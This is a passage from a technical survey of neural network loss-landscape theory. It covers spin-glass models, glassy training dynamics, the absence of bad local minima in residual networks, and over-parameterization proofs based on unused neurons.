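| The inputs follow a standard normal distribution | Any structure in the data |
| Each path has its own independent input | The fact that all paths from one coordinate carry the same number |
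| A few distinct weight values give almost the same predictions | Most of the individual weights |
| All combinations of these values occur about equally often along the paths | The division into layers |
| The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | The weights' freedom to grow or shrink together |

In the network with 7.84 million paths, these assumptions replace the 784 input values with 7.84 million independent random numbers, and the 88,500 weights with about 199. Choromanska and colleagues had some evidence that weights are redundant. When they restricted each weight in a small network to three possible values, accuracy on a subset of MNIST fell by less than 2.5 percentage points.

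The labels also make no difference to the statistics of the landscape. Suppose the loss is the absolute error and the two possible labels are S and −S, where S is the largest value that the averaged output Ŷ can take. The loss is then S − Ŷ for one label and S + Ŷ for the other. Since the coefficients X are as likely to be positive as negative, Ŷ and −Ŷ have the same distribution, and so do the two losses. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŶ) with labels y = ±1, Choromanska and colleagues reach the same result by replacing the maximum with another random switch, independent of the output.

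Kawaguchi pointed out that the final polynomial contains neither the desired outputs nor the non-linearity. It also describes the loss on a single random input, so it leaves out the need to fit many examples with the same weights.

### Critical points in layers

In 2010 the mathematicians Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had worked out how many critical points the spherical spin glass has at each energy. Choromanska and colleagues carried their results over to networks. For large Λ, the following holds with overwhelming probability:

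- No critical point has a loss much below −E₀Λ, the level of the global minimum.
- Every local minimum has a loss below −E∞Λ, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H).
- Above −E∞Λ, every critical point is a saddle whose number of negative Hessian eigenvalues grows with Λ.

In the band between the two levels, the lowest layer contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and the third adds saddles with two. The number of local minima in the band grows exponentially with Λ.

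With three weight matrices, E₀ is about 1.657 and E∞ about 1.633. The average loss over all weight settings is zero, so even the worst local minimum achieves about 98.5% of the largest possible reduction. The band is wider for deeper networks. With ten weight matrices, E₀ is about 2.135 and E∞ about 1.897, so the worst local minimum achieves about 89%.

This claim is weaker than the theorems for linear networks. The landscape has exponentially many bad local minima, but their loss is not far above the global minimum. A search that lands in one of them would take exponentially long to reach the global minimum, because the barriers between minima grow in proportion to Λ. Choromanska and colleagues did not regard this as a practical problem, because the global minimum of the training loss often fits the training data too closely and predicts new data badly.

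They conjectured, but did not prove, that gradient descent ends in the band, and they ran experiments. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 neurons, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The final losses varied less in larger networks, much as in their simulations of the spin glass. This only weakly supports the model, because the comparison used test loss, whereas the theory concerns training loss, and many other explanations could account for the narrower spread.

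Choromanska and colleagues wrote that the connection rests on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". A year later, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked other researchers whether some of the assumptions could be dropped. They considered it unrealistic to assume that each path has its own independent input and that the switches are independent of the data.

### Kawaguchi's reply

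Kawaguchi's 2016 paper, which proved the theorem on deep linear networks, also offered a partial answer to the open problem. It keeps only the first two assumptions in the table: every path is active with the same probability ρ, and the switches are independent of the inputs and the weights. Averaging the path sum over the switches then gives

E[f(x)] = ρ · Σₚ xₚ · wₚ⁽¹⁾wₚ⁽²⁾···wₚ⁽ᴴ⁾.

The averaged output is that of a linear network with the same weights, apart from the factor ρ, which Kawaguchi cancels by rescaling the output. Its squared error is therefore the loss of a linear network, so under the linear theorem's usual conditions on the data, every local minimum is global.

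The result drops five of the spin-glass model's seven assumptions and reaches a stronger conclusion. It covers any number of outputs and restores the labels and the whole training set to the loss. The switches of different paths do not have to be independent of each other, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

The result stops describing real training at the averaging step, because the error of the average output is not the same as the average error. Suppose a network has a single path with weights v and w, which is active half the time, and its output is doubled to compensate. For input 1 and desired output 1, the averaged output is vw and the loss is (vw − 1)², which is zero when vw = 1. But with those weights the network outputs 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so its squared error is always 1. The average squared error is lowest at vw = 1/2, where it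 is still 1/2.

A more serious problem is that the switches of a real ReLU network are not random, because the weights and the input determine each one. The one-neuron ReLU network from the first section, with loss (1 − v·max(0, w))², has a bad local minimum at every point with negative w. Kawaguchi's averaging turns this loss into (vw − 1)², which has none, so it removes the bad minima that the theorem was supposed to rule out. At v = w = −1, for example, the averaged loss is 0, its global minimum, while the real loss is 1 and has zero gradient.

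The two losses can also have very different global minima. On the product-of-coordinates data from the previous section, four ReLU neurons reach a loss of 0, but the averaged network is linear and its loss cannot go below 1.

In the conclusion, Kawaguchi leaves removing the two remaining assumptions to future work. For non-linear networks, the paper establishes only that, under the conditions of the linear theorem, any bad local minimum must come from the activation function, since the linear network with the same layers has none.

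### Testing the random switches

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) tested how far real networks depart from the assumption that all neurons switch on independently with the same probability. Under that assumption, each neuron should be active on nearly the same share of the inputs. With 10,000 inputs, nearly all the shares would lie within one percentage point of their average.

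They measured these shares on MNIST images and random noise, in fully connected and convolutional networks, before training and after training to at least 97% test accuracy. In the ReLU networks, the shares varied widely from neuron to neuron in every case except an untrained fully connected network given noise. The share of neurons active on a given input was more stable. It varied a lot only when they gave noise to a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a case that matters little in practice. They concluded that the assumption is "convincingly violated" in some realistic cases.

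The same paper extended the spin-glass model from the ReLU to any activation function that can be approximated well by straight line segments. The activation function adds a non-random term to the polynomial but leaves the bands of critical points almost unchanged. Baskerville and colleagues saw this as a strength, because the model's conclusions do not depend on a peculiarity of the ReLU, but also as a weakness, because the choice of activation function affects training in practice and the model barely reflects this effect.

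The spin-glass model also predicts that the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution, whereas experiments on trained networks find many eigenvalues near zero and a few very large ones. However, Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, found that the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues in real networks does match random matrix theory, and based new models of the Hessian on that match instead of on a spin glass.

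### Do trained networks behave like glasses?

If networks behaved like spin glasses, training would stop at a loss above the global minimum. When physicists suddenly cool a spin glass, its energy falls towards the top of the band, −E∞Λ, and stays there, because reaching the deeper minima would take exponentially long.

In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared the spin glass with H = 3 to four networks, ranging from one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons to an 18-layer image classifier. They tracked the loss and how far the weights moved between two moments in training. Both the spin glass and the networks showed ageing, meaning that the longer a system had been running, the longer it took to move a given distance. In the networks, this happened while the loss was falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time.

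The networks stopped behaving like the spin glass near the bottom of the landscape. They reached a loss close to zero, the lowest possible value, then stopped ageing and drifted at that level. The spin glass stayed above its global minimum and kept ageing. Unlike the networks, it also showed a plateau, a period in which it is stuck in one region before it moves on. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows down because the landscape has more and more flat directions, not because the search has to cross barriers. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons supports this explanation. It also aged, although it resembles a model proved to have no barriers when its hidden layer is wide enough.

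They then cut that network down to 10 hidden neurons and trained it on CIFAR10. Its loss levelled off above zero, its training dynamics resembled those of a glass, and it showed signs of getting trapped in bad local minima. They conjectured that training has an easy regime for networks with many weights and a hard, glassy regime for networks with few.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, made a similar comparison with structural glasses, in which crowded particles block each other's way. They trained about ten thousand ReLU networks with six hidden layers, mostly to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. The loss fell to nearly zero once a network had about 0.18 weights per training example, or roughly 11,000 weights for 60,000 images. Some larger networks still did not reach so low a loss, and the outcome depended strongly on the starting weights.

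To measure the dynamics, Kerr Winter and Janssen added random noise to gradient descent, with a temperature that set its strength. The time the weights took to move away from their earlier values did not grow without limit at any temperature above zero, although such growth defines a glass. They also found no caging, in which a particle's neighbours temporarily trap it. However, the rate at which the weights lost their resemblance to earlier values agreed with a simplified theory of glasses. Ageing appeared only in networks that were too small to fit the data or were trained with weight decay.

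When weight decay was strong enough, the only minimum found had all weights equal to zero. When it was weaker, the landscape had many minima, and near the threshold between the two cases a few runs spent a long time in a high-loss minimum.

A newer simulation, *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025), found ageing in a different kind of network. The loss fell with the logarithm of time, as the energy does in some spin glasses, but the layers near the input and output were solid while those in the middle were liquid. The polynomial of Choromanska and colleagues cannot reproduce this difference because its assumptions remove the layers.

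## Proofs for residual networks

Other proofs concern networks with a changed design rather than a simplified one. In a residual network, each layer adds a learned correction to its input, so it outputs x + h(x) where an ordinary layer would output h(x). A residual network won an image-classification contest in 2015, and residual layers soon became standard.

The addition changes what small weights do. When all its weights are zero, an ordinary layer outputs zero, whereas a residual layer passes its input on unchanged. Take three linear layers with one neuron each and a single example with input 1 and desired output 2. The ordinary loss is (uvw − 2)², whose gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin. The residual loss is

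((1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) − 2)²,

and at the origin it has a slope of −2 in each of the three weights, so gradient descent makes progress at once. The flat saddle still exists, at a = b = c = −1. In a linear network the residual form only shifts the coordinates, because 1 + a is another name for the weight u. Kawaguchi's theorem therefore still applies, and the benefit is that training, which starts from small weights, now starts in a better part of the same landscape.

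### Linear networks near the identity

Hardt and Ma (2018), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, analysed that part of the landscape. Their network has L layers and equally many inputs and outputs. It computes

(I + A_L)···(I + A₁)x,

where I is the identity matrix and the corrections A₁, …, A_L are square matrices. The desired output is Rx plus random noise, for some fixed matrix R, and the loss is the population squared loss. They measure a correction by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

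Hardt and Ma's first theorem shows that if R has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough, there is a global minimum at which every layer is close to the identity, with a correction of norm at most (4π + 3γ)/L. Here γ depends only on R and is zero if R preserves all lengths. With one neuron per layer and a target of 2, for example, each layer can multiply by the L-th root of 2, so the corrections are 0.26 with three layers, 0.07 with ten and 0.007 with a hundred. Factors close to 1 cannot multiply to −1, which is why the determinant must be positive. They handle negative determinants by adding one extra coordinate to the data and having the network flip its sign.

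Their second theorem concerns the region where every correction has norm below 1. Every critical point in this region is a global minimum, so there are no saddles either. The proof is short. Let E be the difference between the network's matrix and R, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. The gradient with respect to layer i is

2(I + A_{i+1})ᵀ···(I + A_L)ᵀ E Σ (I + A₁)ᵀ···(I + A_{i−1})ᵀ.

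If every correction has norm at most τ, with τ below 1, then I + A_j never shortens a vector to less than 1 − τ of its length, because the correction is too small to cancel the identity. The L − 1 factors around EΣ can therefore reduce its size by at most (1 − τ) to the power L − 1. Squaring this and adding up the layers gives

‖∇f‖² ≥ 4L(1 − τ)^(2L−2) · σ · (f − f*),

where f is the loss, f* its lowest value and σ the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If the inputs span every direction, σ is positive, and the gradient can vanish only where f = f*.

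The bound is useful only when the corrections shrink as the network gets deeper. With τ = 1/L, the power of 1 − τ stays above 0.13 at any depth, but with τ = 1/2 and 50 layers it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. At the norm 4π/L that the first theorem guarantees, the power approaches about 10⁻¹¹ as L grows, though Hardt and Ma did not try to find the best constants.

Outside the region, a layer's correction A can cancel the identity. If two layers have A = −I, both output zero and every gradient vanishes, whatever the value of the loss. Kawaguchi's theorem still rules out bad local minima there, but saddle points can occur. The inequality guarantees convergence to a global minimum only if gradient descent stays inside the region, which the theorem does not establish.

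Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, showed that gradient descent on a linear residual network sometimes fails to reach the global minimum. They assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, and they start each layer's correction to the identity at zero. Gradient descent then reaches the global minimum in a reasonable number of steps if the target matrix R is close enough to the identity, or if R is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues and the network is deep enough. It fails if R is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue and the number of layers L is even.

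The simplest failure occurs when R = −I in two dimensions, a rotation by 180 degrees. Its determinant is 1, and L layers that each rotate by 180/L degrees reproduce it exactly, so a global minimum lies near the identity. But if every layer starts as the identity, the layers all remain equal to the same multiple t of the identity. Their product is t^L times the identity, and t^L is never negative when L is even. Training pushes t towards 0, so the corrections move to the edge of the region, and the loss never falls below that of a network that outputs only zeros. Training that starts slightly away from the identity can escape, but Bartlett and colleagues note that it converges very slowly if it starts very close.

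### One nonlinear block

The claim has to be weaker for networks with non-linear layers. By 2018 researchers knew that ordinary networks with activation functions can have bad local minima even under favourable assumptions. So Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, asked only whether a residual network has any local minimum with a higher loss than the best linear predictor, the linear function of the input with the lowest loss. A residual network can always represent that function by setting its corrections to zero, but training might still get stuck at a point with higher loss.

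Shamir's network has one residual block followed by a linear output:

wᵀ(x + V f_θ(x)).

Here w is a vector, V is a matrix, and f_θ can be any network with weights θ, however deep. If the loss is convex and twice differentiable in the output, and mild smoothness conditions hold, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor. The result needs no assumption about the data.

The proof holds θ fixed and varies only w and V. With u = Vᵀw, the output is w·x + u·f_θ(x), and the loss is convex in the pair (w, u). The best linear predictor w* corresponds to the pair (w*, 0). If w is not zero, small changes to w and V can move (w, u) in any direction, including straight towards (w*, 0). If the loss is lower at (w*, 0), convexity implies that it falls as soon as the pair moves that way, so the starting point was not a local minimum.

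If w is zero, u is zero for every V, so the argument needs second derivatives. Let r be the average, over the data, of f_θ(x) times the slope of the loss at output zero. If r is not zero, changing w and V together lowers the loss at second order, as at the strict saddle of (vw − 1)² at v = w = 0. If r is zero, the gradient with respect to w equals the gradient of a linear predictor at zero, which vanishes only if zero is the best linear predictor.

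Shamir could not extend the second case to several outputs, because w then becomes a matrix W, which can have low rank without being zero. Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, solved this with a technique that Laurent and von Brecht had used for linear networks. They shift V along a direction that W sends to zero, which gives a second local minimum with the same loss. Comparing the gradients at the two minima gives the missing equation. Their theorem requires a convex differentiable loss, and the input dimension and the output dimension of f_θ must each be at least the output dimension of the network.

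They also found that the loss at every local minimum equals the lowest loss of any linear function of x and f_θ(x) together, with θ held fixed. Under squared loss, the block's improvement over the linear predictor is exactly the part of that predictor's error that the block's features account for.

An ordinary ReLU network has no such guarantee, because it can get stuck at a bad local minimum where all its neurons are inactive. If the neurons in a residual network are inactive, w can still fit a linear function of x through the skip connection, which carries x past the block.

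The guarantee covers exact local minima only. Shamir gives an example with the loss ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)². At w = 0 and v = −1/ε, the gradient is zero and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is −ε. For small ε, this saddle is nearly impossible to tell from a minimum, yet its loss is ½ and the linear predictor's is 0. The saddle lies far from the origin, so one might add weight decay to keep training away from it, but this can create bad minima, as it does in deep linear networks. The loss

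(w(1 + v) − 1)² + ¼(w² + v²)

has a local minimum near w = −1, v = −1.6, where it is about 1.05. At w = 0.8 and v = 0, where the network is linear, it is 0.2.

Shamir obtained a guarantee for training itself by changing the network to w·x + v·f_θ(x), which sends the input directly to the output. For every fixed θ, the loss is convex in w and v, so methods for online learning, where the loss may change arbitrarily from step to step, can treat changes in θ as changes in the loss. With high probability, at least one of the networks visited during T steps of stochastic gradient descent, kept within a bounded set, has a loss that exceeds that of the best linear predictor in the set by at most an error proportional to 1/√T.

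### Several blocks

Real residual networks chain many blocks, and the proof for one block does not simply repeat. The proof compares the last block's output with its input, but *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) shows that an earlier block can make the data harder to fit linearly, even when the network is at a global minimum. In its example, the inputs 1, 2.5 and 3 have desired outputs 1, 3 and 2. The first of two blocks turns the inputs into 1, 3 and 4, which raises the error of the best linear fit from 0.32 to 0.38. The second turns them into 1, 3 and 2, an exact fit.

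Their theorem for several blocks handles this by adding geometric conditions. Block l adds V_l φ_l(U_l h) to its input h, where U_l selects what the block reads, V_l determines where it writes, and φ_l can be almost any network. The first block reads the whole input. At a critical point where the loss is twice differentiable, the theorem requires two conditions:

- The outputs of the last block, weighted by the curvature of the loss, span every direction. This usually holds.
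- The rows of U₂, …, U_L together leave at least one direction of the space uncovered.

Under these conditions, either the loss is at most that of the best linear predictor or the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The second condition matters because no later block uses the uncovered direction as input. The skip connections therefore carry a block's output in that direction to the output layer unchanged, so the proof can use a simple change to the weights whose effect can be calculated.

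The second condition holds automatically if U₂, …, U_L together have fewer rows than the input has dimensions. A network with one neuron per block meets it if there are no more blocks than input dimensions, but the condition fails if even one block after the first uses its whole input. Yun and colleagues conjecture that critical points are good even when the condition fails. The theorem also doesn't cover minima at the kinks of a ReLU network, where the loss is not twice differentiable.

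Without either condition, they prove a weaker bound that recalls Hardt and Ma's region. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to the output is bounded, as it is for logistic loss, and the correction in block l changes by at most ρ_l times any change in its input. The loss at any critical point then exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most a constant times

(1 + ρ₁)···(1 + ρ_L) − 1.

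If every ρ_l is 0.1/L, this is below 0.106 at any depth.

Yun and colleagues also compare residual and ordinary networks on six points. The inputs are the integers 0 to 5, and each desired output is the input shifted up or down by a fixed amount ρ, in the order down, down, up, down, up, up. For ρ up to about 1.1, every local minimum of an ordinary network with one ReLU neuron has a loss of at least 8ρ²/15, which is the loss of the best straight line. A residual network with one ReLU neuron has a local minimum with a lower loss. For ρ = 1, the line has a loss of 0.533, and the weights they give for the residual network have a loss of 0.518.

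This example shows less about landscapes than it seems to, because the proof bounds the ordinary network's loss from below at every setting of its weights, including the global minimum. One ReLU neuron with an offset can only produce a line that is flat on one side of a bend, and no such function fits these points better than a straight line. The residual network fits them better because it can produce a bent line that slopes on both sides.

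### How weak the linear benchmark is

A local minimum as good as the best linear predictor can still be very bad. On the product-of-coordinates data from the section on linear networks, the best linear predictor has a loss of 1, while a residual block with four ReLU neurons can fit the points exactly. But if the offsets make all four neurons inactive on every point, the network stays linear under small changes to the weights, and w = 0 is a local minimum with loss 1. This minimum is consistent with the theorems of Shamir and of Kawaguchi and Bengio.

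The gap is also large at realistic sizes. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a linear least-squares fit to 50,000 randomly labelled images has only 3,072 directions to work with and can remove only about 6% of the squared error. Zhang and colleagues' network fitted such labels perfectly, so a guarantee of doing as well as the linear fit explains almost none of its success.

Kawaguchi and Bengio's exact formula is stronger, because it compares the network with the best linear use of its own learned features. But it holds those features fixed, and training the deeper layers is supposed to improve them. Both theorems also assume that every entry of V can change freely, whereas in the convolutional networks used for images, V is a convolution, which repeats the same few weights across the image. Kawaguchi and Bengio leave that case to future work.

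### A skip connection that removes bad minima

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, prove a much stronger conclusion, zero loss, for a much narrower model. It is a teacher-student setting with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and the population squared loss. Student and teacher both compute

b·x + Σᵢ sᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

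where each wᵢ is a direction of length 1, sᵢ is the neuron's output weight, and the learned vector b is a linear skip from input to output, as in Shamir's modified network. Suppose the teacher's output weights are positive, its directions all lie in one plane, and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher. Then every local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss.

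Without the skip, extra neurons are not enough to rule out bad local minima. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with two inputs and three neurons of output weight 1, pointing at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For this teacher, a student without a skip has a bad local minimum at every width of three or more. They first find a strict bad local minimum at width three. They then split one of the student's neurons into several that point the same way and divide its output weight among them, which preserves the minimum at any larger width.

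The difference comes from the identity max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, which splits each neuron into an even part and a linear part. For normally distributed inputs, the two parts contribute separately to the loss. Let C be the loss from the even parts alone, and let tₖ and vₖ be the teacher's output weights and directions. The two losses are

with the skip: C + ½‖b − b₀‖²

without it: C + ⅛‖Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ − Σₖ tₖvₖ‖²,

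where b₀ is the value of b that makes the linear parts match. With the skip, b can move to b₀ without disturbing the neurons, so only C matters. Without it, the neurons have to match the linear part as well, and the second term can hold them at a point that is not a minimum of C.

The rest of the proof shows that C has no bad minima of the relevant kind. At such a minimum, every active student neuron would have to lie in the teacher's plane. Since |z| is the same for a direction and its opposite, each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin, and the student's lines would have to alternate with the teacher's around the circle. That is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the numbers are equal, there is a direction of negative curvature. Generative AI did much of the proof search, and the results are machine-checked in Lean.

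The theorem does not cover minima where some of the student's output weights are negative, and training does not keep those weights non-negative. The proof also requires the teacher's directions to lie in a plane, because it uses the order of lines around a circle. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. For finite data, they rule out only bad minima that are lowest within a ball of fixed radius, and only if the inputs resemble a normal distribution closely enough for that radius. How a learned skip affects the landscape of deeper networks remains an open question.

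## Proofs that rely on an unused neuron

A local minimum that leaves a neuron unused is often easy to recognise as global. If all of a neuron's weights are zero at a local minimum, giving it small non-zero weights cannot lower the loss. If the loss is also convex in the network's output, then no large contribution from a new neuron can lower it either, so the minimum is global. Several theorems of 2017 and 2018 use this argument, and they differ mainly in how they guarantee that an unused neuron exists.

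### Squared neurons as a low-rank matrix

The argument is simplest for a network with one hidden layer, the activation function z² and all output weights fixed at 1. With d inputs and k neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, w_k, the output is

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + ··· + (w_k·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = w₁w₁ᵀ + ··· + w_kw_kᵀ.

The weights affect the output only through M, a symmetric d × d matrix of rank at most k. M is also positive semidefinite, meaning that bᵀMb ≥ 0 for every vector b. As in a linear network, a loss that is convex in the output is convex in M but not in the weights.

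Let G be the matrix of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to M. Suppose that one neuron has zero weights at a local minimum. The proof that this minimum is global has three steps.

1. Change the unused neuron's weights to εb, for a small number ε and any vector b. This adds ε²bbᵀ to M and changes the loss by about ε²·bᵀGb. Since the loss cannot fall, bᵀGb is at least 0 for every b.
2. The gradient with respect to each wⱼ is 2Gwⱼ, so Gwⱼ = 0 for every neuron.
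3. Take any other network of this kind, of any width, with weight vectors u₁, …, u_m. By convexity, its loss is at least the current loss plus Σ uⱼᵀGuⱼ − Σ wⱼᵀGwⱼ. The first sum is not negative, by step 1, and the second is zero, by step 2.

Adding an unused neuron can remove a bad local minimum. In one small example, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the desired outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 2. A network with a single squared neuron has a bad local minimum at w = (1.29, 0), where the squared errors add up to 4.67. Its global minimum is at (0, 1.41), where they add up to 1. If a second neuron with zero weights is added at the bad minimum, changing its weights to (0, ε) lowers the total by about 5.33ε² for small ε, so the point is no longer a local minimum. With two neurons, every local minimum is global and has a total error of 0.4.

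A network can effectively have an unused neuron even when none of its weight vectors is zero. Two neurons with the same weights w produce the same M as one neuron with weights √2·w and another with weights zero. More generally, whenever the weight vectors are linearly dependent, some rotation that mixes the neurons sets one of them to zero without changing M. More than d vectors in d dimensions are always dependent, so a network with more than d neurons always has an unused one. With exactly d neurons, the weight vectors are either dependent or span the whole space. If they span it, Gwⱼ = 0 for every j implies G = 0, so the point is also a global minimum.

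Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro's work on optimisation over positive semidefinite matrices. Burer and Monteiro replaced the large matrix with a product of thin factors, which makes the problem smaller but nonconvex. For a certain class of these problems, a local minimum at which one column of the factor is zero must be global.

### How wide the network must be

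*Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) fixes the output weights, with at least d positive and at least d negative, so the network needs at least 2d neurons. For squared loss and any training set, every local minimum is then global and every saddle point is strict. The theorem does not require weight decay.

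Having output weights of both signs makes the conclusion stronger. If an unused neuron has a positive output weight, bᵀGb is at least 0 for every b, and if one has a negative output weight, bᵀGb is at most 0 for every b. If there are unused neurons of both signs, then G = 0. If one sign has no unused neuron, the weight vectors of that sign span the whole space, and the zero gradient again gives G = 0.

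For almost every choice of inputs, G = 0 also implies that the network fits the data exactly if there are between d and d(d + 1)/2 examples. G is a combination of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, each multiplied by the error on example i. These matrices are then linearly independent, so G can be zero only if every error is zero. With d = 100, a network of 200 squared neurons can fit any labels on 5,050 such examples, and does so at every local minimum.

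Fixing the output weights is essential. With one neuron, a learned output weight v and desired output 1, the loss is (1 − vw²)². Every point with w = 0 and v negative is a bad local minimum, because any change to w makes the output negative and the loss larger. With v fixed at 1, the loss is (1 − w²)², whose only local minima are the global ones at w = 1 and w = −1.

In experiments, far fewer than 2d neurons were enough. For each teacher network with squared neurons, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues generated 100 examples with 20 inputs and ran gradient descent from ten random starts. They counted a landscape as free of bad minima if all ten runs reached a global minimum. The share of such landscapes passed one half at between five and six neurons, when the network has about as many hidden-layer weights as examples. The theorem requires 40 neurons. Ten runs can miss a bad minimum, so the experiment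 shows only that such minima were rarely reached.

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fixed all output weights at 1 and added weight decay. Their first theorem covers any training set and any convex, twice differentiable loss. If the network has at least d neurons, all local minima are global and all saddle points are strict. Unlike in a deep linear network, weight decay does not create bad local minima here. The sum of the squared weights is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so the penalty is linear in M and the loss remains convex in M.

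Du and Lee's second theorem replaces the number of inputs with the number of examples n. It requires

k(k + 1)/2 > n,

with k below d. For 10,000 examples the smallest such width is 141, since 141 × 142/2 = 10,011 while 140 × 141/2 = 9,870. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, with 3,072 inputs each, the second theorem needs 316 neurons and the first needs 3,072.

Du and Lee's proof requires a small random change to the loss. It adds the term Σ wⱼᵀCwⱼ, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix that can be as small as one likes. Suppose the k weight vectors are linearly independent at a critical point, so that no neuron is unused. Because the gradient is zero, a symmetric matrix must send all k vectors to zero. This matrix is the sum of C, a multiple of the identity, and a combination of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The requirement imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions, but the combination has only n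 coefficients. If k(k + 1)/2 > n, the conditions can be met with probability zero for a random C. The weight vectors must therefore be dependent, which gives the unused neuron. The global minimum of the changed loss is close to that of the original, but the theorem does not rule out bad minima in the original loss.

The matrix view also helps explain why a network with many spare neurons can predict new data well. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) treats each xxᵀ as a measurement of an unknown low-rank matrix. For normally distributed inputs, it shows that a student with d squared neurons can learn a teacher with fewer neurons and still generalise. Du and Lee bound the gap between training loss and loss on new data in terms of the size of the weights, regardless of the number of neurons.

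These results apply to sums of squared neurons, which can represent only quadratic functions of the input. Du and Lee acknowledge that practitioners rarely use the quadratic activation, and they left other activations and deeper networks to future work.

### ReLU and other homogeneous activations

Benjamin Haeffele and René Vidal extended the argument to ReLU networks in 2015 and 2017. They used positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying the weights by a number α ≥ 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·max(0, w·x) to the output. Multiplying w and v by α multiplies both this contribution and the weight decay penalty, (λ/2)(‖w‖² + v²), by α².

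Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele explain the proof in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*. Suppose all of a neuron's weights are zero at a local minimum. If they change to √ε·w and √ε·v, for any w and v, the neuron's contribution to the output and its penalty are both proportional to ε. The total of loss and penalty cannot fall when ε is small, so the reduction in loss per unit of ε is at most the penalty per unit of ε. Scaling the neurons already in use slightly up or down shows that, for them together, the reduction in loss equals the penalty. Every network is a sum of such neurons and the loss is convex in their sum, so no network of any width has a lower total. The loss must be differentiable in the output, but the activation function can have a kink.

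The one-neuron ReLU network from the first section shows what this gives. With weight decay its loss is

(1 − v·max(0, w))² + (λ/2)(v² + w²).

The bad local minima at negative w are no longer critical points, because the penalty slopes down towards the origin. If λ is below 2, the origin is not a local minimum either, since the loss at v = w = t is 1 − (2 − λ)t² + t⁴. The only local minimum left is the global one, at v = w = √(1 − λ/2). But gradient descent with small steps still fails whenever w starts negative. The penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, w never becomes positive, and training ends at the origin, where the gradient is zero.

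The theorem requires the output and the penalty to scale by the same power of α when all the weights are multiplied by α. Weight decay doesn't meet this condition for the three-weight linear network with loss (uvw − 1)², because the output grows with the third power of the weights and the penalty with the second. The origin, where all the weights are unused, can then be a bad local minimum. With the penalty λ(|u|³ + |v|³ + |w|³), the theorem applies, and the origin is a local minimum only when it is a global minimum.

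The condition is hard to guarantee because ordinary training does not force any neuron's weights to zero at a local minimum. Haeffele and Vidal show that enough width makes such a point reachable. If there are more neurons than output values over the whole training set, the neurons' contributions are linearly dependent, and one can rescale them without changing the network's output. At a local minimum the penalty also stays constant during this rescaling, so one can continue until some neuron reaches zero. There is therefore a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. For 50,000 images and ten classes, this requires more than 500,000 neurons.

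The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent follows the path, and a local minimum that uses every neuron may be bad. Vidal and colleagues describe checking for this after training by searching for a new neuron that would lower the loss by more than its penalty, and adding it if it exists. For a linear network, the search requires only the largest singular value of a matrix, but for ReLU neurons it is itself a non-convex problem.

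The theorem covers deep networks only if they sum the outputs of parallel subnetworks. The unused part must then be a whole subnetwork, and the width condition applies to the number of subnetworks. Vidal and colleagues leave other deep architectures to future work. Sun and colleagues consider results about only some local minima to be of limited interest on their own, since training may not end at one of them.

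### Adding a neuron that must be unused

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, change the network so that every local minimum has an unused neuron. They start from any network f(x) that sorts examples into two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and add one exponential neuron that connects the input directly to the output:

f(x) + a·exp(w·x + b).

The construction also adds the penalty λa²/2 to the loss, where a is the exponential neuron's output weight. The original network can have any depth, width and activation function. The theorem requires that some setting of the network's weights classifies every example correctly. It also places conditions on the loss that a smoothed hinge loss such as max(0, 1 − yf(x))³ meets. Every local minimum of the new loss is then global. At each one, the exponential neuron contributes nothing, and the original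 network's weights globally minimize the original loss and classify every example correctly.

The first part of the proof shows that a = 0 at every local minimum. Let sᵢ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output, and let S = Σ sᵢ·exp(w·xᵢ + b). The derivatives with respect to a and b must both be zero:

S + λa = 0 and aS = 0.

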